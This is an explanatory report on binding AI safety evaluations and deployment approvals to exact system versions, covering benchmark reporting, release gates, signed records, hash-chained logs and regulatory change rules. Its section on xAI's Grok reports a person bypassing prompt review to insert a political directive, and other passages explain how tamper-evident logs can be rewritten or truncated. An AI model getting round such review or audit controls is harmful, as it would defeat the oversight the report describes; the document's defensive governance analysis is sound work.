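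| Test | Who reported the scores | Version announced in December 2024 | Version released in April 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|
| ARC-AGI-1, semi-private puzzles | ARC Prize | 75.7%; 87.5% with far more computation | 41% at low effort; 53% at medium |
| GPQA Diamond (science questions) | OpenAI | 87.7% | 83.3% |
| AIME 2024 (competition mathematics) | OpenAI | 96.7% | 91.6% |
| SWE-bench Verified (software repairs) | OpenAI | 71.7% | 69.1% |

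ARC Prize gave no score for the released o3 at high effort because too many attempts failed to finish. OpenAI confirmed to ARC Prize that the released o3 was a different model from the one tested in December, tuned for chat and use in products, and that every setting on sale used less computation than the December version. OpenAI had also trained the December version on 75% of ARC-AGI's public training puzzles, as ARC Prize disclosed when it announced the scores.

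The model, its compute budget and its tuning had all changed under one name, so the scores can't show how much each change affected the results. ARC Prize has since listed the December version separately, as o3-preview. If OpenAI had used separate names from the start, it would have prevented most of the confusion.

The score also depended on the set of puzzles. With the smaller amount of computation, the December version scored 82.8% on ARC-AGI's public puzzles, seven points more than on the semi-private ones. Anyone comparing December's public score with April's semi-private score would have overstated the fall.

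### What STREAM and Audit Cards require

McCaslin and colleagues developed STREAM in consultation with 23 experts from government, civil society, universities and AI companies. Its first version covers only chemical and biological benchmarks, although its developers think it would be fairly easy to extend. For each evaluation, a report must state which instances of the model the testers used, whether any was identical to the deployed version, and whether all safeguards were on. If the testers used only earlier or alternative versions, the report must also estimate how much those versions' abilities differ from the deployed model's to get full credit.

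A developer can make that estimate by running both versions on another benchmark, or by describing how their training differed. A brief description in words is enough. The o3 scores show how rough such an estimate can be. The released version scored 2.6 to 5.1 points lower on OpenAI's three tests in the table, but at least 22 points lower on ARC-AGI. An estimate based on the science questions alone would have missed most of the drop on ARC-AGI.

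Staufer and colleagues drew up the Audit Cards checklist for any kind of evaluation, including user studies and attempts to break a model's safeguards. It covers the specific version and components tested, anything left out, the scaffolding and tools, and the auditors' access, time and computing resources. Unlike STREAM's checklist, it also includes a statement of the changes that would make the result obsolete. The hospital could write that its March result no longer applies if the alias points to a new snapshot or anyone edits the prompt or the filter. Staff would then know when to check how much of the old evidence still holds.

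Abraham and Bucknall set out a stricter naming rule in 2026. They use the term *snapshot binding* for a safety evaluation that names a fixed identifier, unique to the tested version, which a customer can request through the API. STREAM's own example answer would not meet this rule. It labels an invented model "Apex 2.7-post", gives a timestamp, and states that the model is identical to the public release. A reader can tell which model was tested, but a customer would still have to find out which identifier to use in the API.

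| What the record must state | STREAM, version 1 | Audit Cards | Snapshot binding |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tested version | Each instance, labelled for each evaluation | Specific version or iteration | A fixed identifier that customers can request |
| Relation to the deployed version | Whether identical; if not, an estimate of the difference for full credit | Not on the checklist | Readers can compare identifiers |
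| Safeguards | Which were active in each evaluation | As part of the auditors' access | Not covered |
| Inference budget | For full credit | Computing resources in general | Not covered |
| Number of runs | For full credit | Left to guidance on each type of test | Not covered |
| Changes that make the result obsolete | Not on the checklist | Yes | Not covered |

None of the three is enough for the hospital on its own, but the hospital could easily combine them. Ojewale and colleagues would add two useful entries to an organisation's own log: the version of the scripts that ran the test, and where the organisation obtained the model, such as a particular API or file store. The source matters because the same model can run behind different filters on different platforms.

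Evaluation reports have lagged behind these proposals. Staufer and colleagues scored 20 reports from 2023 to 2025 on a scale from 0 (nothing reported) to 2 (comprehensive). The reports averaged 1.25 for describing what the testers evaluated but only 0.35 for describing the testers' access and resources, and none stated what would make its results obsolete. The scores are coarse and were assigned manually, and they measure how well the reports describe the tests rather than the quality of the tests.

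Developers may have evaluation details that they leave out of their public reports. *What do model reports say about their ChemBio benchmark evaluations?* (2025), which compares three reports from spring 2025 with STREAM, notes that several developers already share many details with outside bodies such as national AI safety institutes. It also argues that fuller public reports would let a wider range of experts suggest improvements. A hospital or school has no such private channel, so it has only the details in the public report.

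### How system cards name the version

Anthropic's card for Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1, dated 1 September 2026, reports results from the final snapshots unless a section specifies otherwise. This default is sensible for a document of more than 200 pages, provided that Anthropic marks every exception.

Mythos 5.1 and Fable 5.1 have the same weights and differ only in their safeguards, so the record also has to name the configuration tested. Anthropic states in each section which one it tested. It generally uses Mythos 5.1 to measure the model's underlying abilities and Fable 5.1 to measure what the public will experience.

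The card is less clear about what "Mythos 5.1" includes. According to the introduction, Mythos relaxes certain safeguards in fields such as biology for vetted users, while the evaluations section describes it as having no safeguards. Yet Mythos still refuses many malicious requests, and Anthropic also tested a separate helpful-only variant. "No safeguards" probably means without Fable's additional safeguards, but a list of which safeguards were active in each test would remove the doubt.

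The product through which people use the model also matters. When Anthropic tested Mythos 5.1 on claude.ai, its chat website, safety instructions in the system prompt improved the model's handling of harmful requests. A company that builds its own product on the API, with its own system prompt, can't assume the same improvement.

OpenAI's card for GPT-5 and Google's for Gemini 3 Pro, both from 2025, identify versions less precisely. Abraham and Bucknall found that OpenAI calls the tested systems gpt-5-thinking and gpt-5-main, while customers can request a dated snapshot such as gpt-5-2025-08-07. The card does not connect the two, so a customer can't tell which snapshot produced the safety scores. Google's card likewise uses the name of the model family. Both companies have since released newer models, so these cards don't show how they name versions now.

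Anthropic's April 2026 card for Claude Opus 4.7 comes closest to what Abraham and Bucknall want. They give no other provider even partial credit for naming the tested snapshot. According to the card, Anthropic ran its evaluations on the final released snapshot. Customers can request that snapshot by a fixed name, which Google Cloud lists as claude-opus-4-7. Abraham and Bucknall give only partial credit because some figures for dangerous capabilities are the highest scores across several internal snapshots, including versions with their safeguards removed.

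### Reporting the highest score over several snapshots

Developers have good reason to report the highest score when the question is how much harm a model could enable. One correct set of instructions for a weapon may be enough, so an average that includes many failures can be falsely reassuring. A test may also underestimate a model because the prompt was poor or a tool failed. If another snapshot from the same training run succeeds, the developer has reason to suspect that the released one could succeed with better prompting or a little more training. McCaslin and colleagues recommend reporting both the average and the highest score in most cases, but they mean the highest over repeated runs of a single model, so it is clear which model produced it.

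The highest score across several snapshots can still support a claim about the released model. If that score is below the level the developer considers dangerous, and the released snapshot was among those tested, the released snapshot also scored below that level. If the highest score is above that level, a reader can't tell whether the released snapshot exceeded it or only an unreleased one did.

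The maximum also makes comparisons between models unreliable, because it tends to rise with the number of snapshots tested. Suppose that every snapshot of a model and its successor would score 50% on average, and that each measurement has an independent, normally distributed error with a standard deviation of three points. The highest of two measurements will average about 51.7%, and the highest of five about 53.5%. A developer who tested five snapshots of the first model and two of its successor would, on average, report a fall of almost two points. This upward bias errs on the side of caution in decisions about dangerous capabilities, but it can mislead a customer who wants to know whether a new version is safer than the old one.

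Developers could keep the benefit of reporting the maximum score and avoid most of the drawbacks by printing the released snapshot's own score beside it. They would also need to give the number of snapshots tested, and the label and safeguards of the one that scored highest. Customers don't need to be able to request a snapshot by this internal label, but the developer, or an auditor with access to the company's files, must be able to use it to find the same snapshot again.

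## How an approval is tied to a version

Permission to use the system requires an approval record, not just an evaluation record. If the hospital's committee had filled in a complete one in March, it might have looked like this (the codes and dates are invented).

| Field | The committee's entry |
|---|---|
| Version identifier | Manifest c45e206b, with its list of components |
| Evidence relied on | Report of the March trial, hash 7e02ab94: serious errors in 6 of 200 letters |
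| Permitted use | Drafting letters to family doctors after adult outpatient visits |
| Conditions | A doctor reads and signs every letter |
| Waivers | Hospital rules require an attempt to get around the filter before launch; waived until 30 June because only staff use the assistant |
| Approver | The committee's chair, by name and role |
| Time | 12 March, 16:40 |
| Expiry | 12 March of the following year |

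The evidence field contains a hash because a title such as "March trial report" would still apply after someone corrected the report. The approval has an expiry date so that the committee reviews it again even if nobody has noticed a change.

Ojewale and colleagues propose similar fields and add one for the reason behind the decision, which the hospital should also record. If the chair writes that a 3% error rate is acceptable because a doctor reads every letter, next year's committee will know that the approval depends on that review.

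A condition restricts how people may use the system, while a waiver lets the organisation skip a step its own rules require. Ojewale and colleagues log waivers as a separate kind of entry, each with a limit on its duration or scope. If waivers are kept in email threads, nobody can count them, and a waiver without an end date is in effect a change to the rules. In their fictional example, a bank's mortgage assistant recommends an unsuitable product, and the bank's investigators need to know whether engineers released any emergency fixes and who authorised them.

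Even the approver's name can be hard to recover afterwards. In Azarang's survey of delivery platforms, 13 of the 20 build-and-release tools recorded the approver and the time by default, but only 8 of the 27 model and agent platforms did, and 14 had no approval record. Several recorded who requested a deployment but not who approved it. One kept only the name of the last person to edit the entry, so someone who later fixed a typo would replace the approver's name with their own. The figure of eight is rough, because the two rounds of grading agreed on only 16 of the 27 platforms for this question.

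### Why the evidence has to come first

An approval signed before testing ends can't be based on the results, and it can also affect them. The doctors have to judge whether a missing detail is serious, and they may be more lenient once the hospital has announced a launch date.

The simplest check compares the date of the evaluation with the date of the approval. Azarang points out that software can do this wherever a platform records both times, as most of the build tools and a minority of the agent platforms do. Jenkins has an optional setting that records the approver's name, but its documentation doesn't mention a timestamp. Dates are also easy to get wrong or falsify, since anyone filling in a form can enter an earlier date.

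A hash is firmer proof than dates that the report came before the approval, because nobody can write down the hash of a report that doesn't exist yet. If the chair's signed approval contains the report's hash, 7e02ab94, the report existed in exactly that form when the chair signed, even if the recorded dates are wrong.

### A release gate, step by step

A *release gate* is an automatic check that a new version must pass before it goes live. Suppose the hospital's vendor runs one with a list of the people who may sign evaluations and approvals. When an engineer asks to release the assistant, the gate goes through four steps.

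1. It hashes the components that are about to go live, rebuilds the manifest and computes the manifest's hash. It doesn't copy the hash from a label, which might be out of date. In March the result is c45e206b.
2. It looks for a signed evaluation statement about c45e206b. It checks that the signature belongs to a permitted tester and that the results are within the committee's limit, say serious errors in no more than 5% of letters.
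3. It looks for a signed approval that contains both c45e206b and the hash of the evaluation. It checks that the approver had the authority to sign, that the approval covers this clinic, that it hasn't expired and that nobody has withdrawn it.
4. If every check succeeds, the gate releases the system and logs the release. If anything is missing or doesn't match, it refuses and logs the reason.

In July the vendor adds a line to the prompt. The gate computes 1b9f7ad8 and stops at the second step, because nobody has tested that system. The engineer can remove the line, ask for a new test and approval, or seek a waiver. Meanwhile, the approval for c45e206b remains valid, so the vendor can keep running the March version.

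The gate has to block the release when it finds no matching record, and this is easy to get wrong. The release process that Azarang describes had a test suite and a gate that could block a release, but the gate let the release through with an empty identity field in all fourteen evidence records. The cause was a wiring error, which was discovered when an outside tool read the published records. The team fixed it within a week. The four-step gate would have blocked this release at the second step, unless its programmers had let two empty fields count as a match.

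The gate should use the hash that covers only the fields that must match, so that a revised letter template doesn't block a release.

A gate also checks only the changes that pass through it. The provider moved the alias in June and replaced the filter in August, both on its own computers, so the vendor's gate never ran. The vendor can close part of this gap by requesting a fixed snapshot and repeating the comparison every day on the live system. It would still depend on what the provider discloses about the filter.

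### What a signature shows

The gate relies on signed statements. Each signer has a secret private key and a public key that anyone may have. Software uses the private key to compute a signature from the statement. Anyone with the public key can then check that the holder of the private key signed the statement and that nobody has altered it since.

Three open projects cover different parts of what the hospital needs. The first, in-toto, provides a general format for signed statements about software. Each statement lists the files it concerns and their hashes, then the type of claim and the claim itself. One standard type is for test results, so the doctors' findings could go into a statement about c45e206b.

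A SLSA (Supply-chain Levels for Software Artifacts) provenance statement records which source code and which build service produced a file. The SLSA levels reflect how hard it would be to forge that record. With a provenance statement, the vendor could show that the application in use came from the source code its engineers had reviewed, but the statement contains no information about the quality of the letters.

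Model signing, from the Open Source Security Foundation (OpenSSF), does a similar job for weights. A large model usually consists of many files. The signing tool hashes each file and signs a list of the hashes, so anyone who downloads the model can check the whole set against the list. This check establishes who published the files and that they arrived intact. The hospital never downloads the weights, so the check is of little direct use to it, but the model provider could use it to verify its own copy. Such records are still rare. Of the 27 model and agent platforms, Azarang found origin records based on hashes by default only in NVIDIA's model catalogue, and only for models that NVIDIA itself publishes.

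None of these signatures shows that the tests were good. If the doctors had checked 20 easy letters instead of 200 ordinary ones, their signatures would be just as valid. So would the signature of a chair who approved the assistant without opening the report. Azarang notes that in-toto explicitly leaves it to others to judge whether a planned series of steps is sound. A stolen key also produces valid signatures until somebody notices the theft.

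A hash mismatch exposes an audit that someone swaps or edits after recording its hash, but if an auditor invents the results and then signs them, every hash matches. In *AI Deployment Authorisation*, Saparning (2026) proposes a licence for AI systems in high-risk uses and lists fake audits among the frauds that a mismatch would expose, which is true only of audits changed after hashing. Saparning would also refuse a licence when a required type of document is missing, but that doesn't catch invented results either. To catch those, someone has to repeat part of the test or read the original letters.

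### Logs that reveal tampering

Signed records can still go missing, especially the awkward ones. An *append-only log* is meant to prevent this by accepting new entries while making changes to old ones detectable. Ojewale and colleagues do this with a hash chain, in which each entry's hash also covers the hash before it:

hash of entry n = H(contents of entry n, hash of entry n − 1)

The first entry has no predecessor, so it uses a fixed word, GENESIS, in place of a previous hash. Suppose the hospital logs the evaluation on 9 March, the approval on 12 March and the release on 16 March. In May, someone edits the approval to include the children's clinic. The second entry's hash no longer matches its contents. If the editor recalculates that hash, the third entry no longer matches the second. A checking program that replays the chain reports the first mismatch.

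Ojewale and colleagues write that auditors can replay the chain to confirm that nobody has altered or truncated the log. The simple chain in their demonstration software can't fully confirm this. A person who controls the whole file can edit the approval and recalculate every later hash, because the method and starting word are public. Deleting the last few entries is even easier, because the shorter chain still passes every check.

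They suggest two remedies for more demanding uses. Each writer can sign their own entries, and the organisation can send hashes from the log to an outside timestamping service. More simply, the hospital could email the latest hash to the vendor every Friday. If someone later rewrote an entry made before one of those emails, the log would no longer contain the hash in that email.

### Two designs for keeping approvals

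Ojewale and colleagues propose a running log of everything that happens to a model, with approvals, waivers and other human decisions entered beside the technical events. Saparning instead proposes a scheme for deciding whether to permit a deployment. Each deployment receives scores from 0 to 100 for risk, alignment with its intended purpose, effects on third parties, human control and auditability. It passes only if every score reaches the threshold for that country and sector, so a high score for human control can't make up for missing logs. The possible outcomes are approval, approval with conditions and denial.

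The supporting documents go into an *evidence bundle*. Each file has its own hash, and so does the bundle as a whole. The bundle's list of files then goes into an *audit package* with the test results, the scores and the decision. A signed certificate contains the hash of that package.

| | Audit trail (Ojewale and colleagues) | Authorisation certificate (Saparning) |
|---|---|---|
| Main record | A dated log, from training data to incidents | One certificate for each deployment |
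| Who decides | The organisation's own staff | A certifying authority, under a regulator's policy |
| How evidence is attached | References to reports, tickets and risk assessments | Hashed files in a bundle |
| How the version is identified | Model and deployment identifiers, with checksums for some events | A deployment identifier and a description |
| Expiry and withdrawal | Time limits on waivers; rollbacks and suspensions appear as later entries | Expiry date and published revocation |
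| Working software | A small open-source library | None |

The certificate preserves the evidence better. It contains a hash of the audit package, so the evidence must have existed before the certificate, and nobody can change it later without detection. But the certificate's listed fields don't include a hash of the model or its configuration, so an operator could swap the model and keep a valid certificate until somebody noticed that the description no longer fitted. Saparning would revoke a certificate when a system changes beyond its approved scope, but only after somebody detects the change.

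The audit trail is the better record of what happened and when. It also has a useful rule that, for high-risk systems, the log must contain an approval before it can record a completed deployment. The rule doesn't require the evaluation to come before the approval, although an auditor could see the order from the log. The audit trail's weak point is again how it identifies the version. The demonstration library uses a label that the programmer types in. Training software can add checksums, but an approval doesn't have to include them.

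Both designs would be considerably stronger if the approval contained the manifest's hash. In the hospital's case, much of that manifest belongs to the model provider, which may not want to share its log. Ojewale and colleagues sensibly suggest that the provider publish a signed pointer to an entry in its private log, along with a few harmless details such as the model version and the hashes of its files. The vendor could then include those hashes in its manifest without seeing the rest of the log.

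The two proposals also differ in maturity. Ojewale and colleagues have shown that the logging works in a small demonstration, but not that organisations would use it or that it would help investigators reach better conclusions. Saparning offers an untested specification with no formula for the scores. Insurers could perhaps make such a certificate matter by refusing to cover systems without one, as he hopes, but they would first need to trust the scores.

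### How far real projects make the link

Azarang grades a release process by how closely it connects evidence, version and approval. His scale runs from 0 to 4.

| Depth | What must happen before release | Example for the letter assistant |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | Nothing | An engineer releases it |
| 1 | An entitled person approves, with or without evidence | The chair signs |
| 2 | An automatic test passes, but no hash connects the result to a version | A pass labelled "March trial" |
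| 3 | An automatic test passes, and its result is attached to a content hash | A pass for c45e206b |
| 4 | As at depth 3, and the approval refers to the same hash | The chair approves c45e206b |

Depth 2 isn't necessarily safer than depth 1, because one checks a test and the other checks a person. The step from depth 2 to depth 3 is larger. The process with fourteen empty identity fields reached only depth 2 for that release, however thorough its tests may have been.

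Azarang then compared the depth that software projects declare with the depth that an outsider can confirm. He chose 30 public projects on GitHub, a site where developers store and release code. Half had documented that they used SLSA or other tools for signed statements, and the other half were popular, active projects. He based the declared depth on the files that control each project's releases, and the confirmable depth on what the project had published, including files, hashes, signed statements and approvals.

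All 15 adopters of signing tools declared depth 3. The outcomes were as follows.

| What Azarang found | Adopters |
|---|---|
| Built files with hashes and matching signed statements | 5 |
| Built files with hashes, but no signed statement he could find | 2 |
| Source code only, with no built files to check | 7 |
| Undetermined for another reason | 1 |

Five of the seven projects that Azarang could check had therefore kept the link from end to end, or one third of all 15. The seven source-only projects publish their built files on public package registries, which Azarang didn't check, so the low share doesn't show that signing failed. Their signed statements may be in order, but nothing on the release page leads to them, which is a problem for an approver who has an afternoon to check a supplier.

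Azarang reached the figure of seven only after a correction. The first grading counted some source-only projects as falling short, but an outside check found that their release pages had no built files to grade, so he changed nine grades across the two groups to "undetermined". The change seems fair, although he made it after seeing the results. The two rounds of grading matched for only 19 of the 30 achieved depths, but both identified the same five complete successes before any correction. With so few projects, all from one site, the proportions may not hold elsewhere.

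None of the 30 projects declared depth 4, and the study found no public example of an approval that refers to the hash of the tested version. Some projects may do more than is publicly visible, because GitHub shows certain approval settings only to a project's administrators. The projects' releases are ordinary software, so the hashes cover built packages. Even at depth 4, the hash would not cover a prompt or a hosted model outside the package.

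### The software number in a vehicle

Carmakers already work under rules that link a product's version to its approval. In many countries an authority approves a type of vehicle after tests on a representative example, and the manufacturer may then sell others of the same type. Software updates complicate this because they can change a car after it has left the factory. UN Regulation 156, in force since January 2021, addresses this partly through an identifier called the RXSWIN (Regulation X Software Identification Number).

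The X in RXSWIN stands for the number of another UN regulation. Regulation 79 covers steering, so the R79SWIN identifies the software that matters for a car's steering approval. The same car can have other identifiers for other approvals. Under the UN's definition (2021), the manufacturer chooses the identifier, which represents information about the relevant software. It isn't a hash of the software files, so an inspector can't derive it from them.

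The detail is in a register that the manufacturer must keep for every RXSWIN. It lists all the relevant software before and after each update, with version numbers and data such as checksums or hashes for verifying the files. For each update, the manufacturer must also record:

- its purpose, and the systems it may affect
- which of those systems have type approval, and whether they still meet the requirements
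- whether the manufacturer sought approval for the update
- which vehicles should receive it, and whether it suits their last known configuration
- confirmation that the update passed its checks

The documents behind the approval must stay available for at least ten years after production of the vehicle type ends. Few AI developers promise anything comparable, and the snapshot the hospital tested will be shut down a year after the trial.

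The RXSWIN changes only when a software change leads to a new or extended approval. If a small correction needs neither, the number stays the same and only the register shows the new files. This arrangement would suit AI systems well. People would have a reason to pay attention to the short number because it changes only when the approval does, and investigators could still find the exact files in the register. However, somebody must correctly decide which changes are small enough not to need a new or extended approval.

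An inspector reads the number through the car's standard diagnostic socket, the OBD port. In an example presented by Zastrow (2021), of the carmaker Stellantis, the authority issues an extended steering certificate for software numbered R79SWIN 0024. The manufacturer then tells the authority that 0024 is authorised for cars already on the road, and updates those cars through a secured process. At the next periodic inspection, the authorities can check whether the software on the car is authorised. If a manufacturer doesn't store the number in the vehicle, it must declare the software versions to the authority and make them readable through the same socket.

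The inspector still reads only the number the car reports, and doesn't hash the software at the roadside. The regulation requires the manufacturer to protect that number against unauthorised changes and to be able to verify that the installed software matches it. The hospital has less information than the inspector, because a hosted model has no equivalent of the diagnostic socket. The closest equivalent is the model name returned with a response, which doesn't identify the prompt or the filter. A provider could return an approval number with every reply, and an auditor could use it to look up the rest in a register.

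The vehicle rules are still changing. The UN's vehicle forum has adopted a revised version of the regulation by 42 votes to none, according to the *UN R156* page on GlobalAutoRegs, a site that tracks such rules. In May 2026 the forum's experts received a proposal to add software identification provisions to 13 regulations, including those on braking and steering (GlobalAutoRegs, 2026).

### How someone bypassed review at xAI

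An approval process protects a system only if every change to the live version has to go through it. In May 2025, xAI's chatbot Grok gave users responses about "white genocide" in South Africa. Bloomberg Law's *Musk’s xAI Blames Rogue Tampering for ‘White Genocide’ Glitches* (2025) reports that xAI blamed an unauthorised modification, which the company said it had since reversed.

The modification changed the system prompt of the Grok bot that answers posts on the social network X. According to xAI's statement, quoted by IT-Online, the new text directed Grok to give a specific response on a political topic, which violated the company's policies. Someone made the change at about 3:15 a.m. Pacific time on 14 May. Neowin's *Criticism leads xAI to open source Grok system prompts* (2025) notes that xAI didn't disclose who made it.

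xAI did have a review process for prompt changes, and by its own account the person responsible circumvented it. The company didn't explain how. On this account the prompt was the only thing that changed, so an approval for a model snapshot would have looked perfectly in order that morning. An approval for a manifest would have revealed the mismatch, but only if some program had compared the two before the new prompt went live.

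According to Engadget's *Grok kept talking about 'white genocide' due to an 'unauthorized modification'*, the company promised to publish Grok's system prompts on GitHub, add checks to stop employees from changing the prompt without review, and set up a team to watch around the clock for bad answers that automated systems had missed.

xAI soon posted the prompts, as The Decoder (2025) reported. Publication gives outsiders a text to examine and, if xAI keeps it up to date, a dated history of changes. It can't show them that the published prompt is the one in use. The monitoring team can shorten an incident, but it acts only after Grok has given bad answers.

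Only the extra checks could have stopped the change, and xAI gave no details of how they would work. A written rule that employees must ask for review would add little, since the company already had a review process. A stronger check would be built into the serving software, which would load a prompt only after finding a signed approval for its hash. xAI would also have to ensure that no single employee could edit both the prompt and its list of approvers, or that person could bypass this check too.

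Engadget notes that Grok had briefly censored some sources in February, and xAI had blamed an unauthorised change then too. When the May incident happened, one person could apparently still deploy a new prompt to the public without anyone else's agreement.

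## Which changes require a new approval

A review process also needs a rule about which changes require approval. If every edit does, reviewers will spend their time on typo corrections, but if only new models do, a changed prompt or filter can go live unreviewed. The hospital's committee never wrote such a rule, so in June, July and August nobody knew whether to call a meeting.

Lawmakers, buyers and developers have drawn the line in different places.

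| Rule | Trigger | Who decides | What is required | What happens to the old approval |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act, high-risk systems | An unplanned change that affects compliance or alters the intended purpose | The provider, or the outside assessor that issued a certificate | A new assessment | It covers only the unmodified system |
| EU rules for general-purpose models | Further training with more than a third of the original computation | The company that modifies the model | Documentation of the modification | The original developer's duties continue |
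| EU Code of Practice | Good reason to think the case for the model's safety no longer holds | The developer | An updated report to the EU's AI Office | The new report replaces the old one |
| California's SB 53 | A "substantially modified" frontier model | The developer | A public report by the time of release | There is none, because the state doesn't approve models |
| US medical-device rules | A change that could significantly affect safety or effectiveness, unless an agreed plan covers it | The manufacturer first, then the regulator | A new submission, or internal records if the plan covers the change | It extends to changes made under the plan |
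| US federal purchasing clause | A harmful change, or the replacement of a model | The contractor reports it, and the agency decides what to do | A notice, and access to the replacement | The agency can suspend use at any time |

### Substantial modification in EU law

The EU's AI Act requires the provider of a *high-risk* system, such as one that ranks job applicants or marks exams, to complete a *conformity assessment* before selling it. This is a documented check that the system meets the Act's requirements on matters such as data, accuracy and human oversight. A *substantial modification* to the system requires a new assessment. The Act defines such a modification as a change that the provider did not foresee or plan in the first assessment, and that either affects compliance with those requirements or alters the system's intended purpose.

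The provider can avoid repeated assessments by describing future changes in advance. For systems that keep learning after release, the Act explicitly exempts changes that the provider described in the technical documentation for the first assessment.

For most stand-alone high-risk systems, the provider does the assessment itself, so it also decides whether a change is substantial. Some systems need a certificate from an outside assessor, called a *notified body*. The provider must tell the notified body about any change that could affect the system's compliance or intended purpose, and the notified body decides whether to require a new assessment or add a supplement to the certificate.

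None of these duties applies yet. EU lawmakers postponed them from August 2026, partly because technical standards were late, as the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) explains. The new dates are 2 December 2027 for stand-alone high-risk systems and 2 August 2028 for those built into products, according to a Council statement in EEAS's *Artificial Intelligence*. Cuatrecasas' *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published* confirms the first date from the amended Act.

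A system already on the market when the rules start to apply generally falls under them only if its design later changes significantly, although systems meant for public authorities have their own compliance deadline. Providers of older systems therefore have a reason to describe an update as minor.

CERRE's *Evolving AI Systems under the AI Act* (2026) applies the definition to invented cases. CERRE is a Brussels research centre whose members include Apple and Microsoft, which have an interest in a narrow definition, but the cases are useful regardless of its recommendations. In one, a retailer buys a tool that ranks applicants for entry-level shop jobs. The retailer's personnel department then uses the tool to assess existing staff for promotion, feeds it attendance records and adds a feature that analyses video recordings. If the original assessment didn't anticipate these changes, they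 are likely to be substantial, because they alter the tool's purpose, data and functions.

Smaller changes are harder to classify:

- The retailer uses the tool for every job it advertises, without changing the software.
- It retrains the model each year on the last twelve months of applications, and accuracy shifts slightly between demographic groups.
- It uses the vendor's own settings page to change the scoring weights and lower the cut-off for the shortlist.
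- The vendor replaces the underlying language model with a newer one, which significantly affects accuracy.

A technical check is most likely to miss the settings change, because it alters who reaches the shortlist without changing any code or training data. The model replacement resembles the hospital's June update. Whether it counts as substantial depends on what the vendor wrote in its first assessment. CERRE points out that providers therefore have a strategic choice about how broadly to define that assessment. A vendor that lists "newer versions of the underlying model" among the planned changes may avoid a new assessment, but its first assessment must then explain how the vendor will keep future versions within the requirements.

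The customer can also become responsible for assessing the system. If the retailer itself makes a substantial modification, the Act treats it as the provider of the modified system. The same applies to a company that turns a general-purpose assistant into a tool for ranking applicants, even if the company doesn't change the model.

A combination of approved systems can also become unsafe without any of them changing substantially. In another of CERRE's cases, a hospital uses one system to score patients' risk before surgery. A second system bases its suggested doses of anaesthetic partly on that score, and a third uses it to set how readily an alarm is raised on the ward. The first vendor retrains its system on more recent patients, as its agreed plan allows, and it becomes more accurate for elderly people. But a "high" score now describes a different group of patients from the one the other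 vendors used to test their products. The alarm system may get worse even though nobody has altered it. Only the hospital can see the whole arrangement, so it should probably retest the alarms whenever the scoring system changes.

The hospital with the letter assistant may get little help from these rules, because a tool that only drafts letters for a doctor to check may well not be high-risk. If it isn't, the committee has to decide for itself which changes require a new approval.

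### General-purpose models in the EU

The AI Act has separate rules for *general-purpose models*, which can do many kinds of task and which other companies build into their products. A company that modifies one may become its provider. Under the European Commission's July 2025 guidelines, the indicative threshold is a modification that uses more than a third of the original model's training computation.

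Suppose a developer trained a model with 6 × 10^24 arithmetic operations. A hospital group that trains it further on medical notes would become a provider only if that training took more than 2 × 10^24 operations. Customers' fine-tuning usually takes a tiny fraction of that. If the group can't find out or estimate the original figure, the threshold under the guidelines is a third of 10^23 operations, or a third of 10^25 for the most powerful models, which the Act describes as posing *systemic risk*. A company that crosses the threshold for an ordinary general-purpose model has to document only its own modification.

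Computation is easy to count but a poor guide to changes in behaviour. A short round of fine-tuning can weaken a model's refusals with very little computation, and a new system prompt uses no training computation. Abraham and Bucknall note that the threshold mainly concerns fine-tuning and doesn't address many changes to the surrounding system.

The EU's voluntary Code of Practice for general-purpose models, also from July 2025, uses triggers closer to the model's behaviour. Signatories that develop systemic-risk models must give the EU's AI Office a *model report* explaining why they consider the model's risks acceptable. They must update the report if they have reasonable grounds to believe that something has materially undermined that explanation. The Code's examples include further training, new tools, a larger inference budget, a change in how people use the model and a serious incident.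 If developers make the change deliberately, they must finish the update before putting the changed model on the market. They must send the updated report to the AI Office within five business days of finishing it.

The Code also requires an update at least every six months for a developer's most capable models, with exceptions such as when nothing relevant has changed. This is a sensible backstop because it doesn't depend on someone noticing a change. But the developer still judges whether its own explanation holds, and the public doesn't see the full report.

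### SB 53 and developers' own rules

California's SB 53, in effect since January 2026, covers *frontier models*, which it defines as models trained with more than 10^26 operations, counting those used in later fine-tuning. A developer must publish a transparency report before or when it deploys a new frontier model or a "substantially modified version" of an existing one. The report gives basic facts such as the release date, the intended uses and any restrictions. Developers with annual revenue above $500 million must add summaries of their catastrophic risk assessments and of any involvement by outside evaluators. A system card can serve as the report.

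The law doesn't define "substantially modified". Each large developer must explain in its published safety framework how it decides that a model has changed enough to need a new report. Outsiders can compare the developer's conduct with those criteria, and the state can fine a developer that breaks its framework. But a developer that sets a high threshold has to publish fewer reports. "Substantially modified" also refers only to the model itself, so a new filter or system prompt would probably not require a report unless the developer chose to count it.

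The leading companies' frameworks show how different such criteria can be. Under the 2025 version of its Responsible Scaling Policy, Anthropic did a full new assessment when a model was notably more capable than the last one it had fully assessed, which it defined as a gain equivalent to a fourfold increase in training computation. A new assessment was also due once six months' worth of fine-tuning and other improvements had accumulated, even if none was large. Version 3, from February 2026, relies more on reports about the company's models as a group, which Anthropic plans to publish every three to six months. If it releases a significantly more capable model between reports, it discusses how that model affects the latest report.

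OpenAI's April 2025 Preparedness Framework covers every new frontier model planned for release, as well as smaller updates that unexpectedly raise a model's abilities. It also covers changes in how people can use an existing model. If OpenAI lets customers fine-tune a model or download its weights, the company needs a new assessment when the old one no longer reasonably applies. Of the three frameworks, this one most clearly provides for the possibility that the same weights can become riskier.

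Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework, as revised in September 2025, calls for a risk assessment when a new frontier model is first released. A later version needs another assessment if it has meaningful new capabilities or performs materially better.

All three frameworks deal with severe risks such as help with biological weapons or large cyberattacks. An update that doubled the errors in the hospital's letters might not trigger a new assessment under any of them, because it would not increase those risks. As with a system card, an approver who relies on one of these frameworks should record its edition.

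### Agreeing on changes in advance with the FDA

The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) authorises medical devices, including software. A manufacturer normally needs a new submission for a change that could significantly affect safety or effectiveness, or for a major change in the intended use. This rule suits devices that rarely change, such as hip implants, better than models that are updated every few months, so the FDA lets manufacturers include a *predetermined change control plan* in their application. If the agency authorises the plan along with the device, the manufacturer can make the changes described in the plan without another submission.

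According to the FDA's *Marketing Submission Recommendations for a Predetermined Change Control Plan* (2024), which isn't legally binding, a plan has three parts.

**The description of modifications** lists the specific changes the manufacturer intends to make, such as retraining the model on images from additional makes of scanner. "Improve the model" would be too vague. The manufacturer should also state whether updates will be automatic and whether every hospital will get the same update.

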